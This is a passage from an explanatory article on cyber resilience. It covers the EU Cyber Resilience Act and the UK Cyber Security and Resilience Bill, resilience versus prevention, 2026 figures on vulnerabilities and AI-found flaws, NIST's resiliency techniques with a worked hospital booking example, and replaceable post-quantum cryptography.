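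Only one of the 13 properties directly requires a product to keep working. Point (h), as listed in Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, requires products to "protect the availability of essential and basic functions, also after an incident", including through measures against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. A few other points help indirectly by requiring products to limit the damage from an incident, avoid disrupting other devices and networks, and usually let users reset them to their original state. No point sets a recovery time, and the Act doesn't require customers to keep backups or plan for an outage.

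The Cyber Resilience Act therefore focuses more on prevention than its name suggests, but that focus is defensible. The recitals identify two problems: products with widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent updates, and buyers who lack the information to choose secure ones. Manufacturers can help with both. If a flaw in one popular router lets attackers into thousands of businesses, fixing the router is also likely to be cheaper than improving thousands of recovery plans.

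The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026, and most of its other provisions apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that government agencies would hold a running list of unrepaired flaws, which intruders could steal or the agencies could misuse. The final text kept the deadline but allows the team that receives a warning to delay passing it on in exceptional cases. Open-source developers had also feared liability for software they gave away. The Act largely exempts non-commercial projects and gives lighter duties to the foundations that support them.

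### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience* quotes a British definition of cyber resilience as the ability of systems and organizations to withstand cyber events and, "where harm is caused, recover from them". The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on November 12, 2025. Parliament can amend the bill before passing it, so the details here come from the text as introduced.

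The bill builds on regulations from 2018, which already combine prevention and continuity. Operators of essential services, such as water, energy and health care, must manage the risks to their networks, prevent incidents, and minimize the impact of any that occur, to keep the service going. The bill's main change is to cover more of the companies those operators depend on, including data centers, larger firms that manage other organizations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The government's reasons included the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, although the hospitals' own networks were not the target.

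The bill also extends the duty to report to incidents that could significantly affect a service. The 2018 regulations focus on incidents that already have, so an operator that found an intruder who had not yet disrupted anything could have no duty to tell its regulator. Under the bill, organizations must give an initial notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The Irish attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before they encrypted anything, and in such a case the rule helps only if the victim notices and investigates.

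Critics point out that the bill doesn't regulate most of central government, retail or car making. In 2025, cyberattacks stopped Marks & Spencer's online orders for more than six weeks and Jaguar Land Rover's production for about five. The argument for the narrower scope is that people can usually buy clothes elsewhere but can't easily find another water supply or emergency department. That argument is weaker for a large manufacturer, whose suppliers may run out of money while its factories are closed.

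## How does resilience differ from preventing attacks?

Prevention is meant to stop attacks from succeeding, while resilience is meant to keep essential functions going when one does. Most organizations need both, but the two sometimes conflict. Specialists disagree about whether resilience is part of security, mostly because some define security more broadly than others.

### What resilience engineers assume

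Ross and colleagues start from the work an organization has to do, whereas much security practice starts from the information that needs protecting. These starting points can lead to different plans. A hospital that ranks its systems by how sensitive their data is will probably put patient records first. If it starts from emergency surgery instead, it may find that its operating theaters depend on a program that schedules instrument sterilization, even though that program holds no sensitive data.

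They also assume that conditions keep changing. Skilled attackers learn from experience, and their methods later become cheap tools for less skilled ones. Defenders also change their systems, for instance by moving data to cloud services. A defense that worked last year may therefore no longer work, even if the defense itself is unchanged.

The best-known assumption of cyber resilience is that a skilled attacker will get in and stay. Some measures therefore have to work even if nobody has noticed the attacker. If a hospital replaces a server with a clean copy every week, it removes any intruder hidden on that server, although the intruder may come back the same way. Antivirus software, by contrast, does nothing about an intruder it fails to recognize. Some damage, such as altered data, may become apparent only after long observation or a forensic investigation.

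Björck, Henkel and colleagues (2015) reach a similar position from the study of organizations. They define cyber resilience as "the ability to continuously deliver the intended outcome despite adverse cyber events" and contrast it with cybersecurity on five points. In their account, cybersecurity protects computer systems, tries to make them fail-safe, adds security from outside, relies on a single layer of protection and deals with one organization at a time. Cyber resilience protects business delivery, makes failure tolerable ("safe-to-fail"), builds security in, uses several layers of protection and considers a whole network of organizations.

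The contrast in objectives is the most useful of the five. The contrasts about layers and building security in are less fair. Security specialists were recommending both long before 2015, so these two contrasts describe poor cybersecurity better than cybersecurity in general.

### Is resilience part of security?

NIST's publications give different answers. One NIST definition, from SP 800-37, treats security as the result of protective measures that let an organization perform its mission despite threats to its systems. Those measures may include deterrence, avoidance, prevention, detection, recovery and correction. Ross and colleagues conclude that this definition "overlaps with but does not subsume cyber resiliency", because the listed measures don't cover all the strategies that resiliency uses. The gap probably lies between detection and recovery, since the list doesn't clearly cover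 accepting damage to one part of a system so that the rest can keep working, or redesigning the system afterwards.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is being revised, states that "security includes resilience". The same passage calls the two "related but distinct", which is consistent if resilience is part of security. But the passage uses resilience in two senses. The sentence about inclusion describes it as returning to normal after an adverse event, which fits any definition of security that mentions recovery. A few lines earlier, resilience also covers withstanding unexpected changes in how people use a system. Such changes need not involve an attacker, so few security departments would regard them as their job.

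The answer therefore depends on which definition of security one starts with. Ross and colleagues quote several:

| Definition of security or cybersecurity | What it covers | Is resilience included? |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199, a federal standard | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Only partly, through availability |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Preventing, detecting and responding to attacks | Only partly; recovery is not mentioned |
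| Circular A-130 | Preventing damage to computers and communications, protecting them and restoring them | Recovery is, but keeping the mission going is not mentioned |
| SP 800-160 Vol. 1 | Freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable loss of assets | Yes, if the ability to do the work counts as an asset |

Ross and colleagues count a capability as an intangible asset, so a hospital that can no longer operate on patients has suffered a security failure under the broadest definition of security. Under that definition, cyber resiliency engineering is a specialty within systems security engineering.

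Other writers include prevention in resilience. The European Court of Auditors, whose definition Fraunhofer quotes, counts preventing cyberattacks as part of cyber resilience, along with preparing for, withstanding and recovering from them. The NIST framework also has an objective called "prevent or avoid", and one suggested measure of it is the time an organization takes to install a fix. Yet Global Risk Institute's *The cyber resilience of financial institutions* notes that in 2011 Bodeau and Graubart, two of the people behind the NIST framework, treated cybersecurity as a broader idea than resilience.

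None of these choices is wrong, but an organization that mixes them can leave work undone. If a hospital's security department is responsible only for confidentiality, integrity and availability, someone else has to decide which clinics reopen first and who prints the paper forms. Similarly, a customer with a contract for "cybersecurity" could reasonably expect the supplier to restore its computers under the wording of Circular A-130, but would have a weaker case under the wording of the Cybersecurity Framework.

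### Related properties of systems

Reliability is the ability to function under stated conditions for a stated time. Those conditions usually leave out deliberate attacks, and they can't include attack methods that nobody has invented yet. Fault tolerance goes further because it allows for the failure of a part, but an attacker can cause a fault, imitate one, or use one to conceal an attack.

Survivability is closer to resilience. One definition that Ross and colleagues quote limits survivability to disturbances of finite duration, while resilience engineering also covers repeated disturbances and lasting changes. The US military's "cyber survivability" is the same idea as cyber resiliency, applied to weapons and their supporting infrastructure.

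Business continuity doesn't depend on secure computers. A hospital could keep running on paper forms while attackers fully controlled its computers. It could also restore the same vulnerable system after every attack, which would meet a continuity target but would not count as adapting.

Zero trust is an approach to security in which an organization does not automatically trust users or devices because they are inside its network. It has much in common with cyber resiliency, including the assumption that threats may already be inside and techniques such as dividing a network into separate segments. However, zero trust aims to prevent unauthorized access. A hospital might check every request perfectly and still be unable to operate if the checking service went down.

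NIST uses the less common spelling "resiliency" because Ross and colleagues didn't want readers to take their subject for a branch of resilience engineering, a neighboring field that deals with all kinds of systems and aims to restore the earlier state "as closely as possible". After an attack, restoring the earlier state often also restores the weakness the attacker used.

### When security and continuity conflict

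Installers call an electric door lock "fail-safe" if it unlocks when the power fails, and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A fail-safe lock lets people escape a fire, but it also lets a thief walk in. A fail-secure lock keeps thieves out, but staff can't get in either. A hospital might reasonably want a fail-safe lock on a ward and a fail-secure lock on the outside of a drug storeroom, with a handle that always works from inside.

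*Considérations technologiques* (2025), a note from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, separates protection against accidents from protection against deliberate harm. An electronic lock is difficult to design because one mechanism has to provide both. A backup battery only delays the choice between the two. According to the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization's *Cyber Resilience*, engineers of dependable systems prefer a system to keep providing full service if it can, otherwise to preserve its safety requirement, and to stop only as a last resort. For the lock, someone still has to decide whose safety comes first.

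NIST says a primary objective of systems security engineering is to make systems "securely resilient", so that they stay secure throughout a disruption. But Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run briefly in an insecure or unsafe state to continue or rebuild its functions. They let the people who depend on the system set the priorities. A hospital that drops its password checks in an emergency can limit the risk by deciding beforehand who may order it and when the checks will resume.

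Defenders can also cause disruption themselves. The Irish health service shut down its network to contain ransomware. In the same month, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, halted the entire pipeline to contain a ransomware attack and paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins (Hubbard, 2023). The shutdown lasted six days, gasoline prices rose to a six-year high and stations ran out of fuel. Stopping may still have been the right decision, since the company couldn't be sure how far the attackers would get, but it had no way to isolate the attack and keep pumping.

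Urgent repairs carry a similar risk. On November 17, 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report two official explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The NSA said the outage happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that it happened after flaws were patched in PHP, a programming language many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws, and an October alert had led to urgent calls for updates. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after the patching.

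The explanations are compatible if the NSA installed the patches during planned maintenance, but neither is detailed enough to show whether haste caused the outage. A fix installed slowly can also cause an outage. Microsoft traced part of its own outage that month to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.

AI can write patches quickly, but some of them create new problems. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the software did. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers, who work for the security company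 1Password, had picked hard cases, and the makers of both models have since released stronger ones. Even so, a hospital that installs a flawed patch in a hurry may lose a function it needs and remain open to attack.

### Do the 2026 figures support assuming a breach?

Organizations that catalog software flaws recorded more than 100,000 new ones between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, takes the count from the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. If defenders can't fix flaws as fast as researchers find them, it seems safer to plan for some attackers getting through.

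The strongest evidence against that conclusion is that attackers use only a small share of flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, and reports that the share has stayed stable. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports a share of about 1% for flaws that AI discovered. A hospital that could identify the flaws attackers use, and fixed them first, could ignore most of the rest for a while.

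Even if attackers use only a small share of new flaws, an organization whose software has many of them can still be at risk. Suppose that a hospital's software contains 200 of the year's new flaws, and that each has an independent 1.4% chance of being used in an attack somewhere. The chance that attackers use at least one of the 200 is 1 − 0.986²⁰⁰, or about 94%, so the hospital very probably has at least one flaw that it needs to fix before somebody tries it there. The chance of a break-in is a different figure, because the hospital may install the fixes in time and attackers may choose other targets. The 94% is also only a rough estimate, since flaws in the same product aren't really independent.

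The percentage of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is also doubtful. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of figures on software flaws, deliberately doesn't calculate it. The number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers, which doesn't affect how many flaws attackers use. Catalogs of exploited flaws can list only attacks that someone has noticed.

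Defenders also have less time. KIberblick reports that, by VulnCheck's count, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security firm Rapid7 found much faster exploitation, with 71% starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Both figures can't be true of the same set of flaws, so the two companies are presumably counting different ones.

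The fastest attacks leave almost no time for prevention. In November 2026, VulnCheck placed decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program for managing patient records, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official identifiers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers used eight flaws, although more than 100 were published in OpenEMR that month, so here too most flaws went unused. VulnCheck left the decoys vulnerable on purpose, and the experiment can't show how many real clinics lost data, but it suggests that a clinic that installed updates monthly would have been too late.

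Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them, at least where outsiders can check. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its AI models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes an analysis of the project's public figures from November 2 by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. The project had produced 37,966 findings, and 7,349 of them appeared in a public ledger. Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, which left 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers, and 193 had yet to be reported.

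These numbers probably make the repair effort look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some reports also don't warrant action. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, judged that 19 of the 34 reports he examined from Anthropic described no vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports known attacks on only two of the 442 officially numbered flaws it attributes to Anthropic.

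People still have to check reports of possible flaws, and there aren't enough reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Attackers with similar tools don't need to check every candidate, because one working flaw may be enough.

Together, the figures support the claim that any large organization will have unfixed flaws and that attackers will sometimes get to one before it is fixed. They don't establish the NIST framework's stronger claim that a skilled intruder is inside every network. That claim is hard to test because an organization that finds no intruder can't rule out a well-hidden one. Assuming there is an intruder makes most sense where a breach would do severe harm. A hospital should plan on that assumption for its operating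 theaters, but a small shop may benefit more from automatic updates and a good backup.

The US government has started to combine prevention with resilience. According to KIberblick, a June 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets federal agencies' deadlines for fixing security flaws based on how exposed a system is and whether attackers already use the flaw. In the worst cases, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and also investigate whether someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

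### Is resilience a fashionable excuse?

Some critics suspect that resilience is mostly a new label. Holmström, Andersson and Wenngren, in *Towards operationalizing cyber resilience*, observe that much of the literature prescribes what organizations should do, with little description of what resilience looks like in practice. The wording of laws and policies adds to the suspicion. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, is mainly about prevention.

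The criticism of the term "resilience" is fair when using it changes nothing, but weaker when an organization makes different decisions because of it, such as rehearsing a week without computers. GCSCC's *Cyber Resilience Compass* (2025), which draws on organizations' own experience, reports their advice to assume that significant incidents will occur. This advice comes from people who already favor the idea, so it is weak evidence that the approach works.

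A more serious worry is that resilience gives managers and software companies a reason to neglect prevention, because paying to stop breaches can seem pointless if they are inevitable. *Cyber resilience versus cybersecurity as legal aspiration* warns that resilience could even replace cybersecurity as a goal of engineering and regulation.

The NIST framework does not support neglecting prevention, because it assumes a foundation of security and many of its techniques depend on working security controls. Neglecting prevention can also cost more than better recovery saves. Ross and colleagues note that most risk models combine the likelihood of a harmful event, the likelihood that it has an impact and the size of that impact. Suppose that a hospital faces a serious attack every two years on average, that one attack in five succeeds and that each successful attack costs $20 million. The expected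 loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $2 million a year. If the hospital neglects prevention and half of the attacks succeed, the expected loss rises to $5 million a year. Even if better recovery halved the cost of each successful attack, the expected loss would be $2.5 million a year, which is still more than before.

Recovery also can't undo the theft of confidential data. A hospital that rebuilds its servers from backups still can't retrieve the copies of patients' records that attackers took. Encrypting records and deleting those it no longer needs can limit the harm, but only if the hospital does so before the theft.

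## How is a cyber-resilient system designed?

Engineers who follow the NIST framework decide which work a system must keep doing, look for ways an attack or accident could stop that work, and choose a few techniques to keep it going. The framework offers many techniques and a method for choosing among them, but there is much less evidence about how well the chosen techniques work in practice.

### Goals and objectives

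Ross and colleagues built the framework in levels. The upper levels describe what a system should achieve, and the lower ones describe how engineers can achieve it. At the top are the four goals:

- Anticipate: stay prepared for adversity, using current information about threats.
- Withstand: continue essential functions despite adversity.
- Recover: restore functions during and after adversity. The hard part is often deciding how far to trust restored data, because an attacker may use the confusion to get back in.
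- Adapt: change functions, or whatever supports them, as technology, threats and the organization's own work change.

In MITRE's earlier version of the framework, the last goal was "evolve", defined as making changes to minimize future harm. NIST's version is broader because it also covers changes such as a new regulation or the retirement of an old product.

The goals are too general to design from, so engineers start their analysis with eight objectives, most of which support more than one goal.

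| Objective | Meaning | Goals it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or avoid | Stop an attack from succeeding or a harmful condition from arising | Anticipate, withstand |
| Prepare | Keep realistic plans for the adversity that the organization expects | All four |
| Continue | Keep essential functions going as long and as well as possible | Withstand, recover |
| Constrain | Limit the damage | Withstand, recover |
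| Reconstitute | Restore as much as possible afterwards | Recover |
| Understand | Know what the work depends on and what condition those resources are in | All four |
| Transform | Change the way people work | Recover, adapt |
| Re-architect | Change the structure of the systems | Recover, adapt |

Each organization restates these objectives in its own terms and ranks them. For a hospital, "continue" might become "an urgent patient can always get an appointment".

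### The fourteen techniques

A technique is a class of technologies and practices that serves one or more objectives. The last column of the table shows whether a technique depends on someone or something detecting a problem first.

| Technique | What it involves | Everyday example | Does it depend on detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive response | Changing plans quickly as conditions change | A bus driver takes another route around a flooded road | Yes |
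| Analytic monitoring | Collecting and comparing signs of trouble all the time | A shopkeeper checks the till against the stock and the camera footage | It is a form of detection |
| Contextual awareness | Keeping an up-to-date picture of threats and of what the work depends on | A chef knows which dishes to drop if the fish delivery is late | It is a form of detection |
| Coordinated protection | Making sure that defenses work together | A fire drill tests whether locked doors open when the alarm rings | No |
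| Deception | Misleading attackers or hiding things from them | A family on vacation leaves a lamp on a timer | No |
| Diversity | Using different kinds of equipment so that one flaw can't disable all of it | A household with an electric stove also owns a gas camping stove | No |
| Dynamic positioning | Spreading resources out and moving them | A jeweler divides the stock among several safes and sometimes moves it | Partly |
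| Non-persistence | Keeping things only as long as necessary | A hotel key card stops working at checkout | No |
| Privilege restriction | Giving people and programs only the access they need | A cleaner's key opens the offices but not the safe | Partly |
| Realignment | Separating essential work from everything else and removing what it doesn't need | A taxi company stops making sales calls on its dispatch line | No |
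| Redundancy | Keeping protected spares | A car carries a spare tire | No |
| Segmentation | Dividing a system so that damage can't spread | A building has fire doors between its wings | Partly |
| Substantiated integrity | Checking whether anyone or anything has altered something important | A medicine bottle has a seal | No |
| Unpredictability | Changing things at random | A guard varies the times of the rounds | No |

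The techniques can be carried out through 50 more specific approaches. Redundancy, for example, has three: protected backups, surplus capacity and copies in several places. Diversity has six, including different operating systems, different communication routes and different suppliers. Ross and colleagues kept the definitions of the techniques broad so that they would not need rewriting whenever technology changed.

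Most of the techniques are older than the framework. All but two, deception and unpredictability, also help against accidents. Those two work by misleading an attacker, so they don't help against events such as hurricanes.

Techniques for handling accidents often need changes before they work against attackers. For example, engineers commonly check whether a file has changed by calculating a short number from its contents, called a checksum, and comparing it with the one recorded earlier. A simple checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the file can calculate a matching checksum. The handbook therefore calls for cryptographic checksums with a digital signature, which an attacker can't forge without the signer's secret key.

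Backups and diversity can provide less protection than expected when the alternatives share a weakness. A backup server of the same design as the main one is vulnerable to the same malicious software, and two products from different companies may contain the same flawed component.

### Which techniques work against a hidden attacker?

Eight of the fourteen techniques can work even if nobody knows that an attacker is present. For example, a spare server of a different design may survive an unnoticed attack that disables the main one. Analytic monitoring and contextual awareness are forms of detection, and adaptive response depends on at least one of them.

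Segmentation, privilege restriction and dynamic positioning each include some approaches that need detection and some that don't. A hospital can keep its network divided, staff access limited and data split across several machines at all times, without detecting anything. It does need detection to decide when to isolate a suspect computer or withdraw one person's access during an incident, and it usually needs a warning to move data away from danger.

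Suppose that isolating an infected computer prevents 90% of the damage from an attack, but the hospital notices skilled intruders in time in only one of five attacks. Isolation then prevents 18% of the damage on average. Rebuilding the computer every night would be more useful even if it prevented only 40%, because it happens whether or not anyone notices the intruders.

A hospital still needs detection, because staff will not look for how an intruder got in unless they know there was one. Substantiated integrity is useful because a program that refuses to load altered files protects the system automatically and gives staff a reason to investigate.

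### Design principles

Ross and colleagues add 19 design principles, which are short rules drawn from engineers' experience. Five are strategic and guide the whole project:

- Focus on common critical assets. Protect what is essential to several functions first, because money and staff are limited.
- Support agility and architect for adaptability. Build the system so that people can rearrange and replace its parts.
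- Reduce attack surfaces. Give attackers fewer places to get in, including through suppliers and staff.
- Assume compromised resources. Design the system so that it still works if attackers control part of it.
- Expect adversaries to evolve. Don't prepare only for attacks that have already happened.

The fourth principle assumes that an attacker may control any component, including the most trusted ones. It therefore conflicts with hierarchical protection, a traditional security rule under which a component needs no protection from more trusted components.

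The other 14 principles are structural, meaning they apply directly to the system's design. Four limit how far an intruder can get by limiting the need for trust, controlling what others can see and use, containing behavior, and layering defenses and partitioning resources. Three help the system survive the loss of a part by managing diversity, maintaining redundancy, and letting resources run in more than one place. Another three help defenders respond by using data on the system's health, maintaining situational awareness, and managing resources according to risk.

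The last four apply even when nobody has seen an attack. Engineers should keep components short-lived, check repeatedly whether they are trustworthy, change what attackers can reach, and make sure deception doesn't confuse legitimate users.

No system can follow all of this guidance at once. For example, adding diverse spares gives attackers more targets, which conflicts with the goal of reducing attack surfaces. NIST tells organizations they can choose which parts of the framework to use and adapt them.

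### A hospital booking service in five steps

The handbook's method has five steps, illustrated here with an invented booking service at a small hospital. The service takes 200 bookings a day, 40 of them urgent, and has two web servers and a database.

#### Understand the context

Engineers find out who is responsible for the system, how it is built, how people use it and what threatens it. For example, a hospital's booking service depends on the hospital's login system and on an outside company that sends text messages. Its essential function is to give urgent patients an appointment and show each clinic who is coming that day, while routine bookings and reminders can wait.

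The threats include ransomware, floods of traffic and power failures. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an August 2026 open letter that organizations, including hospitals, had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI. A small hospital should still expect more attackers to have good tools.

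#### Set the baseline

The engineers list existing defenses and gaps, then decide how to judge improvements. Suppose the hospital makes a backup every night but keeps it on the same network as the database. Suppose also that in a rehearsal without computers, staff needed three hours to make the first urgent booking. The hospital decides that staff should be able to make that booking within 30 minutes, and that an incident should never cause it to lose more than an hour of booking data.

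#### Analyze the system

In this step, engineers work out which losses would stop the hospital's essential function. The answer can change during the day, since the list of appointments matters most just before the clinics open. They also work out an attacker's likely routes. For example, an attacker might break into a web server, use it to reach the database, delete the backup and then encrypt everything. A move that appears in several such scenarios, like the one from the web server to the database, is a good place to start making improvements.

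#### Compare alternatives

Engineers then describe possible solutions and compare their benefits, costs and side effects. For this service, four techniques seem worth considering.

| Technique | How the hospital uses it | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | It makes hourly backups that the main network can't alter, and prints the day's appointments each morning | It loses at most an hour of bookings, and clinics can work from paper | Storage, regular tests of the backups, and printed patient data that staff must lock away |
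| Segmentation | Staff take urgent bookings by telephone and enter them through a separate part of the network | A flood of traffic to the public page doesn't stop urgent bookings | A third server, more rules to maintain, and a less complete view for monitoring tools |
| Non-persistence | It rebuilds both web servers from a clean copy every night | Any intruder hidden on those servers loses that foothold | Ten minutes of downtime a night, and lost evidence |
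| Analytic monitoring | It collects records of activity from every server and reviews them | Staff may find an intruder, and learn how the intruder got in | Several hours of staff time a week, much of it spent on false alarms |

Non-persistence conflicts with analytic monitoring because each rebuild deletes traces that could show what an intruder did. The hospital can reduce the problem by sending records to another machine as they are created. It will still lose some evidence, such as malicious software that existed only in a server's memory.

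The engineers also have to choose how often to rebuild each server. If an intruder arrives at a random time, a nightly rebuild leaves them on the server for 12 hours on average, and a weekly one for three and a half days. If each rebuild takes ten minutes, nightly rebuilds cause about 61 hours of downtime a year and weekly ones about nine. The hospital can avoid most of this downtime by rebuilding one server while the other handles the work.

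An attacker who knows a fixed schedule can also break in just after a rebuild and have almost a full day before the next one. Varying the time makes this harder. Unpredictability always supplements another technique in this way. But even a perfect schedule wouldn't protect the database, which an intruder may need only minutes to reach.

#### Recommend a plan

The last step is a phased plan that gives the costs and benefits of each phase. The hospital might begin with the backups and the printed list, which are cheap and don't depend on anything else, and then separate the urgent bookings. It should start collecting records before it starts the nightly rebuilds, because the rebuilds would otherwise destroy the only copy of some evidence.

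Ross and colleagues advise engineers to analyze the combination again instead of adding up the scores of its parts, and to check whether it creates new risks. Here, the machine that stores the backups becomes a target, and someone could steal the printed list.

In the attack described earlier, the hospital's booking service fell to 30% of its usual capacity for six hours. With this design, staff could probably have taken all urgent bookings even if the public page had stopped completely. That would not be true if both routes shared the internet connection that the attackers flooded.

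### Replaceable cryptography

The booking service uses cryptography to protect patients' connections and to sign the clean copy of its servers. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on RSA and elliptic curves, two families of methods that are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Replacing such methods before attackers can break them is an example of the "adapt" goal.

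Organizations were already doing this because a powerful enough quantum computer could break both families. NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the change "a historic transition" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The change became more urgent in December 2026 for a different reason. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general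 collapse of encryption is imminent.

NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The US government urged organizations on December 2 to adopt the standards faster, and eight large technology companies supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their migrations in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

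Work that organizations began because of quantum computers therefore also protects them against weaknesses that AI helped to find. This was partly luck, since the new standards could have had the same weaknesses. Newer methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method. The attack affected no system in use, but an organization that permanently builds one new method into its systems may face the same problem again.

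The more durable solution is to make the cryptography easy to replace. In the framework this is "evolvability", one of the approaches to realignment. Suppose that every program in the booking service gets its encryption from one shared component, and that a setting in this component selects the method. The hospital can then switch in four stages:

1. List every place that uses cryptography, including old devices and suppliers' systems.
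2. Install the new method alongside the old one and test it.
3. Issue new keys, and sign the clean server copies again.
4. Turn off the old method.

The list matters more than usual in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the affected methods, so the hospital can't replace only those.

This design has drawbacks. A flaw in the shared component affects every program that uses it. While both methods are running, an attacker may also be able to force a connection to use the weaker one. Switching can't protect data that attackers have already copied. If they copied encrypted patient records last year and the old method is later broken, they will be able to read those records.

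### Links to controls and known attacks

The framework describes kinds of solutions, but an organization has to put specific safeguards, or controls, in place. Ross and colleagues searched NIST's catalog of controls, SP 800-53, for those that directly support cyber resiliency. They generally left out a control if its main purpose was ordinary security or keeping operations going through natural disasters. They then checked whether each remaining control matched one of the framework's techniques or approaches.

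A rule that two people must approve a critical action passed because it restricts privileges. Most building-entry controls failed because they keep attackers out instead of limiting what they can do inside. Checks that software is up to date generally failed too. The resulting list supplements ordinary security, and a hospital that followed only this list would be badly protected. The list is also narrower than the framework's definition of cyber resiliency, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

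When NIST published the 2021 revision, Ross and colleagues explained that it matched the list to the current edition of SP 800-53 and adopted ATT&CK as its single catalog of attacks. ATT&CK is MITRE's public collection of methods that real attackers have used. For many of these methods, an appendix identifies approaches and controls that could hinder them. For example, closing the browser when it isn't needed makes it harder for an attacker using a malicious browser extension to stay hidden. A new appendix does the same for industrial control systems. Organizations may use a different catalog, and the handbook warns against preparing only for cataloged attacks.

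The NIST glossary cites SP 800-172 Rev. 3 for its definition of cyber resiliency. That publication applies to organizations outside the government that hold sensitive government information, so contractors may first encounter the framework's language there.

### Does the framework improve outcomes?

The handbook doesn't compare organizations that used the framework with similar ones that didn't. Its tables linking techniques to objectives and attacks record expert judgments about what a technique could do. These are useful for finding gaps, but they don't show how much harm a technique has prevented.

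Ross and colleagues say engineers can compare possible solutions using either expert ratings or measurements from models, laboratories and test environments. They note that engineers typically don't take these measurements on systems in daily use. A laboratory test can show that a server rebuilds correctly in ten minutes, but not whether a busy hospital will keep its clean copy up to date.

Threat coverage, one of the suggested scores, shows how a mapping can mislead. It counts an attacker's action as covered if the defenses have at least one effect on it. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which the attacker must complete. One set of defenses makes success 5% less likely at each of nine steps. It covers 90% of the steps, but the attack still succeeds about 63% as often as before (0.95⁹). A defense that blocks 90% of attempts at a single step covers only 10% of the steps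 but reduces successful attacks by 90%. The handbook acknowledges that two techniques with the same listed effect can differ greatly in strength, and it suggests more detailed scores for organizations that have the necessary information.

Real incidents provide some evidence for individual techniques. In the attack on Ireland's health service, monitoring helped Beaumont Hospital, and a shortage of offline backups hurt the health service. But monitoring and protected backups were both standard advice before the framework existed, so these cases don't show that choosing techniques with this framework works better than following a short list of basic precautions.

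Better evidence would be hard to collect because serious attacks on any one organization are rare, attackers change their methods, and victims often keep the details private. The framework is probably most useful for prompting engineers to ask questions they would otherwise miss, such as whether a backup has the same flaw as the original. A hospital can also test its own choices by rehearsing the same outage before and after a change and comparing how long urgent bookings stop. However, a rehearsal is easier to handle than a real attack because its organizers usually follow a script, while a real attacker can change plans.

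## How can resilience be measured?

Engineers usually measure resilience by recording how well a system performs during a disruption and comparing that with its normal performance. The calculation is simple, but it is much harder to choose what to record or to know whether a system's performance in one attack helps predict how it will perform in the next.

### The performance curve

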